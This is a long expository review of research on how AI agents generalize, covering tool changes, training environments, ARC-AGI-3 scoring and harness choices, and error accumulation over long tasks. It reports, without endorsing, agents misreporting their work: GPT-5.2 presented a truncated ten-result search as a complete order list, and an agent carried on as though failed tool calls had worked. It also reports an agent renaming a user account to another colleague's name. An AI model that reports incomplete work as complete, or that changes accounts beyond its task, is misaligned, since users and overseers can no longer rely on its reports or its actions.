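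Both had more difficulty when a familiar tool name had a new meaning. The researchers kept the old name, rewrote the description so that the tool no longer did the job, and added a new tool that did. For example, they now described the distance tool as returning a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. In one transcript, the agent acknowledged the new description, called the tool anyway and gave the result as its answer.

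In the silent-failure tests, a tool returned an empty result with no warning, although another tool could have done the same job. Both agents lost more than a quarter of their accuracy. The extra choice of tool did not cause this drop, because both did well (81.8% and 89.2%) when a spare tool was available and nothing was broken. The averages understate the damage, because many of the 880 tasks never needed the broken tool. Questions about distance make up 28% of the data, and the imitation-trained agent lost 24.5 points when the distance tool failed silently, a large part of what it could have lost.

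The agent trained by reinforcement learning recovered almost completely when an error message named the replacement, but it was much worse at working out from an empty result that something had gone wrong. The imitation-trained agent often carried on as though the failed call had worked, possibly because its training examples contained only successful calls.

Reversing the dependencies lowered scores the most. The loop now ran from name to phone number to coordinates and back to name. The descriptions gave the new order, but both agents frequently acted as if the old one still applied. This test also gave the tools new names, but the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost about 5 points from random names alone, so most of its 48-point loss probably came from the new order. The size of the other agent's loss is less certain, because it scored only 13–17% at three earlier points in its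 training.

The domain shift moved the agents from place records to medical registration. This looked like the largest change, but it lowered the score of the agent trained by reinforcement learning by only 3.5 points. Every medical tool had an exact counterpart among the original 12, so the same sequence of steps still worked. Surface differences are therefore a poor guide to how hard a new environment will be.

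Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly produces a more adaptable agent than imitation training does. The wording tests are a large exception. Adding irrelevant text around the request lowered the reinforcement-learning agent's score by 30 points and the imitation-trained agent's by 7, so the usually stronger agent scored well below the other.

Some of the skill still transferred despite these drops. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on the reversed tasks from 20.2% to 43.6%, a gain of about 23 points, compared with 62 in the familiar setting and 61 in the medical one.

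### What a small, older model can show

Because Lv and colleagues knew everything their agents had practised, they could attribute each drop in performance to a specific change. They also replaced the artificial distance tool with a commercial driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared, so they weren't limited to invented data.

We can't assume that frontier agents would show drops of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and learned one family of tasks with a dozen tools. Commercial agents learn from a far wider range of material, which may well include renamed tools and broken connections.

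Practice can remove most of these weaknesses. The researchers retrained the imitation agent with altered examples making up 30% of its data. In the hardest version of the changed-meaning test, the agent had lost about 50% of its accuracy relative to familiar conditions, but after retraining it lost only 4%. When a necessary tool had failed and no alternative existed, it reported that the task was impossible 99.6% of the time, up from 0.2%. But each kind of practice helped mainly with its own problem. Training with only the impossible-task examples raised that reporting rate to 99.2%, but the agent still lost 39% of its accuracy on the changed-meaning test. A frontier agent might therefore pass all these tests only because its developer had anticipated them.

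There is some evidence that larger models make similar mistakes. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. GPT-5.2 set the search tool to return at most ten results per call. It got exactly ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. Other frontier models of the time made the same mistake. As with the silent failures, nothing in the result indicated that it was incomplete. The example shows that scale alone had not removed the problem by early 2026, but it does not show how often the problem occurred. Developers have since replaced those models.

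### Why training leaves gaps

One proposed cause of unevenness is that training concentrates on tasks where a computer can check success. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt and many attempts at the same task. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, point out that environments which provide both are costly to build, and that building them for companies' private systems may not be feasible. A software project often comes with tests that a program can rerun thousands of times, whereas a negotiation with a supplier does not.

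This fits the general pattern of agents doing better at mathematics and software than at office work, but the availability of automatic checking can't fully explain that pattern. Programs do most of the grading on OSWorld 2.0, and agents still failed many of its tasks. Building a realistic office environment may be a bigger obstacle than grading the work done in it.

Another possible explanation is how heavily each subject was covered in the large amounts of text a model first learned from. *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 survey of training environments, attributes strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to heavy coverage in that text, and reports minimal transfer in abstract logic, which the text covers less. To separate this explanation from checkability, researchers could compare a subject that has plenty of text but no reliable checker with a newly invented puzzle that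 has a perfect checker but no text. If the same amount of practice produced equal gains in both, checkability would not explain much.

A second proposed cause is that developers choose which environments to train on. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with three and seven billion parameters, each copy in one of five environments: an online shop, question answering with a search engine, household chores, a grid world and a crafting game. They then tested every copy in all five.

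Each copy gained between 15 and 79 points in the environment it had trained in, but about 3.4 points on average in the other four. Training in different environments was thus enough to give identical models very different strengths.

The average hides large gains and large losses. Training on search raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent had learned to search for key details and pick them out of long pages. Training in the grid world lowered the same score to 10.3. The grid world lists the allowed actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent came to depend on that list, which the shop doesn't provide.

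Losses were more common when Liu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in four environments. Training in the online shop raised its success there by 24 points but cut its success at household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%, a relative drop of 58%. When the model was first trained to imitate examples from three of the environments, including household chores, shop training reduced the household score by only 22%. But in the box-pushing game Sokoban, which the examples left out, the effect of shop training went from a 2% gain to a 36% loss.

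These losses don't seem to come from limited model capacity. When Xi and colleagues trained their larger model in all five environments one after another, it performed about as well as a copy trained in all five together. In a shorter sequence, the agent's shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3 after it then learned the crafting game.

If developers' choices explain why commercial agents are uneven, companies with different priorities should produce agents with different weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues found that capability profiles varied more across capabilities than across model families, which counts against this explanation unless the companies mostly choose similar environments. Stronger evidence would require a developer to disclose what it trained on. If its agents improved just as much in the areas it had left out, the explanation would be wrong.

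The third proposed cause is that agents memorise procedures, and the reversed dependencies are the best evidence for it. The medical test can't show whether they do, because a memorised sequence would still have worked there. If an agent practised only one order and then did equally well in both, that would be strong evidence against memorisation.

Xi and colleagues trained their larger model only on shopping tasks that it had found easy, and its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. It could not have done that by replaying memorized solutions. The agent seems to have learned how the shop works well enough to handle other tasks there, though much of what it learned did not apply elsewhere.

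### Whether broader training helps

If gaps come from narrow practice, training in more environments should close some of them. To test this, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built environments automatically in *Agent-World*. They took themes from published tool servers, tool documentation and industrial product specifications. For each theme, one AI agent searched the web for real data and assembled a database, and another wrote tools to read and change the database, along with tests for those tools. After discarding the tools that failed, they had 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools.

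The researchers created many of the tasks by starting with the solution. A program chose a chain of tools, the system ran the chain to get the answer, and a language model wrote a request that would need those steps without naming the tools. The researchers first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate 40,000 worked examples from a ByteDance model, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Between rounds, another agent looked for the models' weaknesses and generated more tasks aimed at them.

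To measure the effect of variety, the researchers increased the number of environments in steps from zero to 1,978 and tested the results on parts of three outside benchmarks. The average score across database work, web search, extended tool use and airline customer service rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Scores rose fastest between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that.

Web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%, accounts for about half of that rise. The starting average also matches the published scores of the original Qwen3-8B, before any imitation training, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from the variety of environments.

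Broad training left the agents' abilities uneven. On MCP-Mark, which tests work with real software services, the larger model's score on databases rose from 9.5% to 38.1%. Its score stayed at 4.4% on the code-sharing site GitHub and rose from zero to 3.6% on the note-taking service Notion. The agent was better on average, but the gap between its best and worst results on this benchmark grew from under 10 points to more than 34.

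Some of these tests may also have resembled the training environments. The training themes came partly from published servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, and MCP-Mark tests agents on servers of the same kind. The paper's main text describes no check for overlap. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has much less in common with databases and tool calls. The 8-billion-parameter agent did better on it than the original model but solved only 6.5% of the puzzles.

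Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI instead trained an agent in a single, detailed environment, their company's Corecraft. It simulates a retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and the agent handles customer support with 23 tools. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of specific criteria for each answer. A language model checked each answer against its criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. This allows reinforcement learning on work with no single correct output, such as an email to a customer, but it relies on the language model checking answers accurately.

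The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model with 357 billion parameters, on one pass through 1,000 tasks. The share of 150 held-out tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores on outside benchmarks also rose, from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. It gained 2.0 and 4.5 points on two tests of simple and parallel tool calls.

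Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't train a comparison model in a cruder version of the company. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that realism is essential. In their study, Llama's success rate in a simulated science laboratory fell from 18% to 13% after practice at the puzzle Sokoban, and from 18% to 10% after practice at realistic household chores.

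How much information the agent had to sort through and how much planning the tasks required seemed to matter more. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of information by adding irrelevant details to the training environments, such as the colour of a wall. This improved success in the other environments by 6% to 43% relative to ordinary training. The evidence for planning is weaker because they did not vary it separately and had only four environments to compare.

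Corecraft's tests differed in how closely they resembled the training environment. The 150 held-back tasks were new but involved the same company and tools. τ²-Bench Retail involves a different shop but much the same job. Toolathlon differs more, since its tasks include running computer clusters and grading coursework, although 11 of them also involve e-commerce. The agent gained 11.4, 7.4 and 6.8 points on these tests respectively, which suggests that a good part of what it learned was useful outside customer support.

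The gains come from comparing the same model before and after training, so earlier exposure to the benchmarks can't explain them by itself. But GLM 4.6's developer had already trained it, possibly on cluster management or coursework, so the 1,000 support tasks may have either taught it something new or made it more reliable at using skills it already had.

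## ARC-AGI-3: a test of unfamiliar environments and what its scores depended on

A tester who can't see a developer's training data can still write new environments and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, took this approach with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that come without instructions. When it released them in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By early December one model had scored 100%, but it scored 70.3% in a harness that kept less of its earlier work.

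### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The model learns from the harness that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

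The designers kept numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go" out of the games. They allowed only ideas that almost everyone has, for example that objects persist when something covers them, or that unsupported things fall. Each game has at least six levels. Random play sometimes wins the first, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In a game called CD82, for instance, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it to reproduce a target picture.

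The foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games for its official scores. These carry a small risk of leaking, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. The foundation reserves another 55 for a competition. It does not publish official scores for the public games because a developer could prepare for them. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves that people had made.

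### How people set the standard

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. Individual players did much worse. According to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players who tried the game R11L solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did.

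Finishing a level is not enough for a good score, because the agent also has to finish it in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is

*S = (h/a)²*

An agent that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. Reasoning and other internal steps don't count as actions. Squaring the ratio penalizes agents that try everything until something works. The formula would give 1% for 100 actions, but the foundation stops official runs at five times the human count, which is 50 actions in this example, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

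At launch, *h* was the count of the second-best player, and a level score could not exceed 1. In April the foundation changed *h* to the median player's count, because an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline unreachable. It also raised the cap to 1.15, which lets an agent make up for one slow level by being quick on others. (In ARC Prize's documentation, 1.15 is the maximum level score, whereas the formula in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32.)

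A game's score weights each level by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. An agent that completes five of six levels can get at most 15/21, or 71%, however efficient it is. No game score can exceed 100%.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, because the median covers only people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

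### From below 1% to 100%

Models scored far below even that level in March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the first published scores, which ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok-4.20 to 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the foundation's April paper, scores ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Differences this small are weak evidence that one model was better than another.

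Two newer models did no better that spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which drew on 160 recordings of their play and reasoning. The most common fault, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, was that the models identified what single actions did but couldn't put the observations together. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

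Scores began to rise in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the model had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. After reviewing the recordings, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the harness caused much of the model's confusion.

Sol produces private reasoning before each visible reply. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the games, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much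 text.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every developer's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

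The competition results of 4 December showed the same pattern with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapter but 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
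| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
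| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

Several widely repeated comparisons use scores that aren't comparable. After OpenAI's July experiment, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. Even in the same harness, Sol scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so the comparison can't show which model was ahead.

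In September, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and many reports contrasted its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own earlier coverage made the same mistake. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

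### How retained reasoning changed the value of effort

Astra has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before each reply. ARC Prize ran the model at several levels in both harnesses and published the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
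| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Moving from medium to maximum effort added 24.1 points in the standard harness but only 0.2 points in the adapter. Using the adapter instead of the standard harness added 59.8 points at medium effort and 35.9 at maximum. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of each setting depends on the other. Testing effort only in the adapter would have suggested that it hardly mattered.

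The 100% ceiling could explain most of the difference, because at medium effort the adapter run had only 1.6 points left to gain. It is fairer to compare the share of the missing points that extra effort recovered. In the standard harness, it recovered 24.1 of 61.4 points, or 39%. Recovering the same share with the adapter would have added 0.6 points and given Astra a score of 99.0%, compared with the 98.6% it got.

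That shortfall of 0.4 points is too small to interpret. With 55 games, a single game is worth 1.8 points, and ARC Prize's testing policy states that each score comes from one run. High effort even beat maximum effort by 1.3 points in the adapter. Effort may therefore be useless once the model keeps its reasoning, or it may be as useful as before but have almost nothing left to improve.

Cost has no such ceiling. Higher effort made the runs cheaper overall, because Astra needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. From medium to maximum effort, the cost fell by 46% in the standard harness but only by 10% in the adapter. This suggests that effort did matter less in the adapter, although some of the saving in the standard harness may have come from leaving fewer levels unsolved, since an agent keeps playing an unsolved level until it runs out of moves.

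Comparing only successful runs avoids that problem. There were 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, and on those the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A likely reason is that in the standard harness Astra has to work out the game again from its notes at each turn, and extra effort improves that reconstruction. The model has less to reconstruct if its earlier reasoning is still available. OpenAI saw the same effect with Sol, which thought for less time before each action once it could see its earlier reasoning.

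Another result complicates this explanation. TNW reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. A model that does no separate reasoning should have little reasoning to retain, so much of the benefit may come from how the adapter keeps or summarises the record of play. Separating these effects would require testing each feature by itself on games where the adapter scores nearer 50%.

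### Which harness is fair

The foundation chose a bare harness to measure the model, not the skill of the people who built software around it. It argues in its paper that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with a new task, since ordinary people at the testing centre solve the games without any.

OpenAI argued that retaining reasoning is not special help. The company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex run that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model in conditions its users rarely encounter. Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted this point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any paying developer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings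 for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The Provider Adapter is legitimate under that rule because it relies on documented features that OpenAI sells to everyone. It also seems closer to the foundation's aim of giving people and models the same conditions. Human players remember why they made their last move, and it would be unfair to erase that memory after every turn.

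The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, because every model in it depends on notes that it wrote itself. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that an adapter carries forward, and each company's adapter works differently, so a gap between two companies' adapter scores may reflect their software as much as their models. ARC Prize now tests in both harnesses and labels the results, reasoning that the two measure different things.

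The choice of harness affects which model looks best. In the December results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in the adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness, a drop of about 48 points, compared with 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 was first in the standard harness, but ARC Prize's list of results puts it at 97.7%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Fable 5.2's score presumably comes from the adapter, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the standard harness, so the list makes progress between July and November look faster than it was in either setup.

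### Whether the gains show general skill

A harness built by people who know the games can raise a score without making the model better at learning. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One, from Duke University, let the model run code to search and transform the record of what it had seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it, but on BP35 it scored 0% in both cases.

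TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, so both TR87 and BP35 were apparently new to them, although The Decoder's launch report presents the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The result is better evidence that the harness helped unevenly than that it worked only on games its builders had worked with. BP35 was also harder for people. Two of 14 solved it, compared with six of 12 for TR87.

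Teams later got much higher scores from Opus 5 by changing the software around it. Strands Agents, for example, reports 99.95% with its own harness. But outside teams normally have only the public games, and the foundation's replay program had already shown that a perfect score on those can mean little.

The foundation also concluded from TR87 that models could see the games well enough and lacked only the right strategy. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of how well models discover the rules of text games, gives some reason to doubt this. It rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids, and people lost the efficiency advantage they had on the originals. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Still, part of the early gap may have come from trouble reading a large grid, and the Duke harness could have hidden that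 trouble by using code to read the grid.

Astra's result is stronger evidence of general skill, because the games were private and the adapter contained nothing specific to them. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. The spring models had failed to do this. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

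Training could have produced the same behaviour in a narrower way. A developer can generate thousands of games in the style of the public ones and let a model practise on them, so that a private game is new only in its details. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, where the puzzles represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour.

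The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games different from the public ones, and it watches the gap between scores on the two sets for signs of overfitting. That gap is currently hard to interpret because the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, which fits Sol's two scores, while its November policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

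Systems built for these games can evidently learn much of the benchmark. Tufa Labs won the competition's 2025 preview with 12.58% on three hidden games, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. In December 2026 the same team won the full competition with 72.56%, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness, although the games were different. A high score is therefore weak evidence of broad ability unless the agent also does well elsewhere.

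Astra's results elsewhere were mixed. TNW cites tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent company, in which Astra scored 61 on a broad index of model ability, the same as its predecessor. It improved at long pieces of knowledge work and made fewer false statements, but got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Astra could learn almost any of the foundation's games, but it still failed most of the business workflows on AutomationBench.

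ARC Prize itself points out how those tasks differ from the games. In ARC-AGI-3, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each level has a fixed goal that the player can eventually find. ARC Prize therefore declined to call Astra's result evidence of human-level general intelligence. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

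## How reasoning, planning and tool use combine over many steps

Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the job with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 50-step job only 36% of the time, and a 100-step job like the invoice reconciliation 13% of the time.

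Repairing errors makes a large difference. If the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of completing the job becomes

*P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ*

If 80% of errors are repaired, the rate of lasting errors in the example falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the agent finishes 82% of 50-step jobs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the basic formula round to find the longest job that an agent can complete at a given success rate *s*:

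*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

For a success rate of one half, *H* is about 34 steps when *p* is 98%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but would make the longest feasible job ten times longer.

The formula assumes that a step in a long job is as easy as the same step alone, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that all steps are equally hard. The version with repair also assumes that the agent repairs every kind of error equally well. Experiments have found exceptions to all four assumptions.

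### Parts that work separately but not together

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions that combined two facts, many of them about celebrities. The models often answered a separate question about each fact correctly but got the combined question wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer that Banff National Park is in Canada and that Canada's capital is Ottawa, yet fail to name the capital of the country that contains the park. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

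*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap exactly. Suppose *f* takes a park to its country and *g* takes a country to its capital. The gap is the share of examples in which the model gets *f(x)* right from *x* and *g(f(x))* right from *f(x)*, but gets *g(f(x))* wrong from *x* alone. The paper found the gap in newer models too.

Making models larger did not close the gap. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) summarises research showing that larger models get better at working out the intermediate answer internally (here, Canada) but hardly any better at the second step. The task is much easier for a model that can write down "Canada" before continuing, so for simple factual questions these results are mainly of historical interest.

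On harder problems, a model can solve each intermediate step and still fail the full problem, even when it is given the intermediate answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) divided mathematics problems into milestones and found this composition gap in 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. Excluding grading errors reduced the range to 24–37%. In one family, the small model Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed the full problem in all eight, even when given both answers. Another model given the same information solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

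One explanation resembles the earlier account of distribution shift. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that combining skills creates situations that never arise when a model practises each skill alone. A low error rate during practice therefore puts no limit on the error rate in those situations.

Performance can fall when tasks are combined, even if the tasks are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several independent questions into one prompt, using only questions the model had solved in all three separate attempts. With ten GPQA science questions per prompt, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about seven points.

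The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains more of them. In open models, whose reasoning the researchers could measure, the amount per question shrank roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.54, where *k* is the number of questions. With ten questions, each got about 29% of the reasoning it would have received alone. The effect was largest for questions that needed long reasoning. In a less demanding test, with six unselected questions per prompt, Opus 5's score fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%.

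### Carrying out a known plan

An agent can also fail at a long job even when it knows exactly what to do. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

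Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Lookup and addition alone caused almost no errors, even over long runs. The difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

These models answered without reasoning first. In a second test, the researchers supplied all the words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, these results correspond to one uncorrected error in roughly 9,750, 1,940 and 540 steps, respectively. All three models date from 2025, but the comparison shows how small differences in reliability at each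 step can become large differences in the length of list a model can handle.

A tool can remove most of the steps. An agent that can run code could add up 2,176 numbers with a short program. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a similar case, where models that couldn't write out the full solution to a long puzzle could write a program that produced it. In the simple formula, using a tool this way lowers *n* rather than raising *p*. If a program reduced the invoice job from 100 steps to five, an agent with 98% accuracy per step would finish it 90% of the time instead of 13%. The program would still need correct inputs, and someone would have to judge whether a credit note explained a discrepancy.

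Tools don't help as much when the model has to carry information between them. In Pai and Xian (2026), *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model called them in order and passed four numbers from one call to the next. Thirty-four sessions produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 sessions ended without an answer, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. The tools returned correct results throughout the failed runs, and the model's most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order.

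Much newer agents still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether agents can build working 3D worlds in code. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run in Anthropic's Claude Code harness) scored about a fifth as much with 13 stages as with only a few stages. Astra's score fell least in OpenAI's Codex harness. The longer tasks may also have been harder at each stage, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

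### How one error leads to others

In the running-total experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Either the growing text or the model's earlier mistakes could have caused this. Sinha and colleagues separated the two possible causes by rewriting the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring its accuracy on turn 100.

Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the researchers added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going,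 so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when all their earlier answers were wrong, so the effect in its original form may matter less for today's reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues also judged that 20% to 48% of failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that deciding which steps in those runs were wrong is subjective.

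An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number each record in a long series. Partway through, Serval added ten to one of the numbers in the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

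Counting wrong steps can exaggerate the number of separate mistakes. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) traces a run of 64 dependent steps in which the first error came at step 14. Of the 45 wrong steps, 19 came directly from missing information, 26 inherited an earlier error, and none was a new mistake in calculation.

If the error rate rises during a job, short tests will give too optimistic a forecast for long ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate at step *d* as a straight line:

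*e(d) = e₀ + γd/L*

Here *e₀* is the initial error rate, *γ* controls how fast it rises, and *L* is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier work. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the fiftieth. The agent finishes about 36% of 50-step jobs, the same as with a constant 2%. But if the rate keeps rising, the agent finishes under 5% of 100-step jobs, compared with 13% at the constant rate. The paper's measurements, which covered 60 steps, showed only a modest effect of this kind.

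In realistic work, errors spread through the environment as well as the agent's own text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Waiting made sense because the agent believed it had asked Alex. Correcting that belief would have let it continue, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

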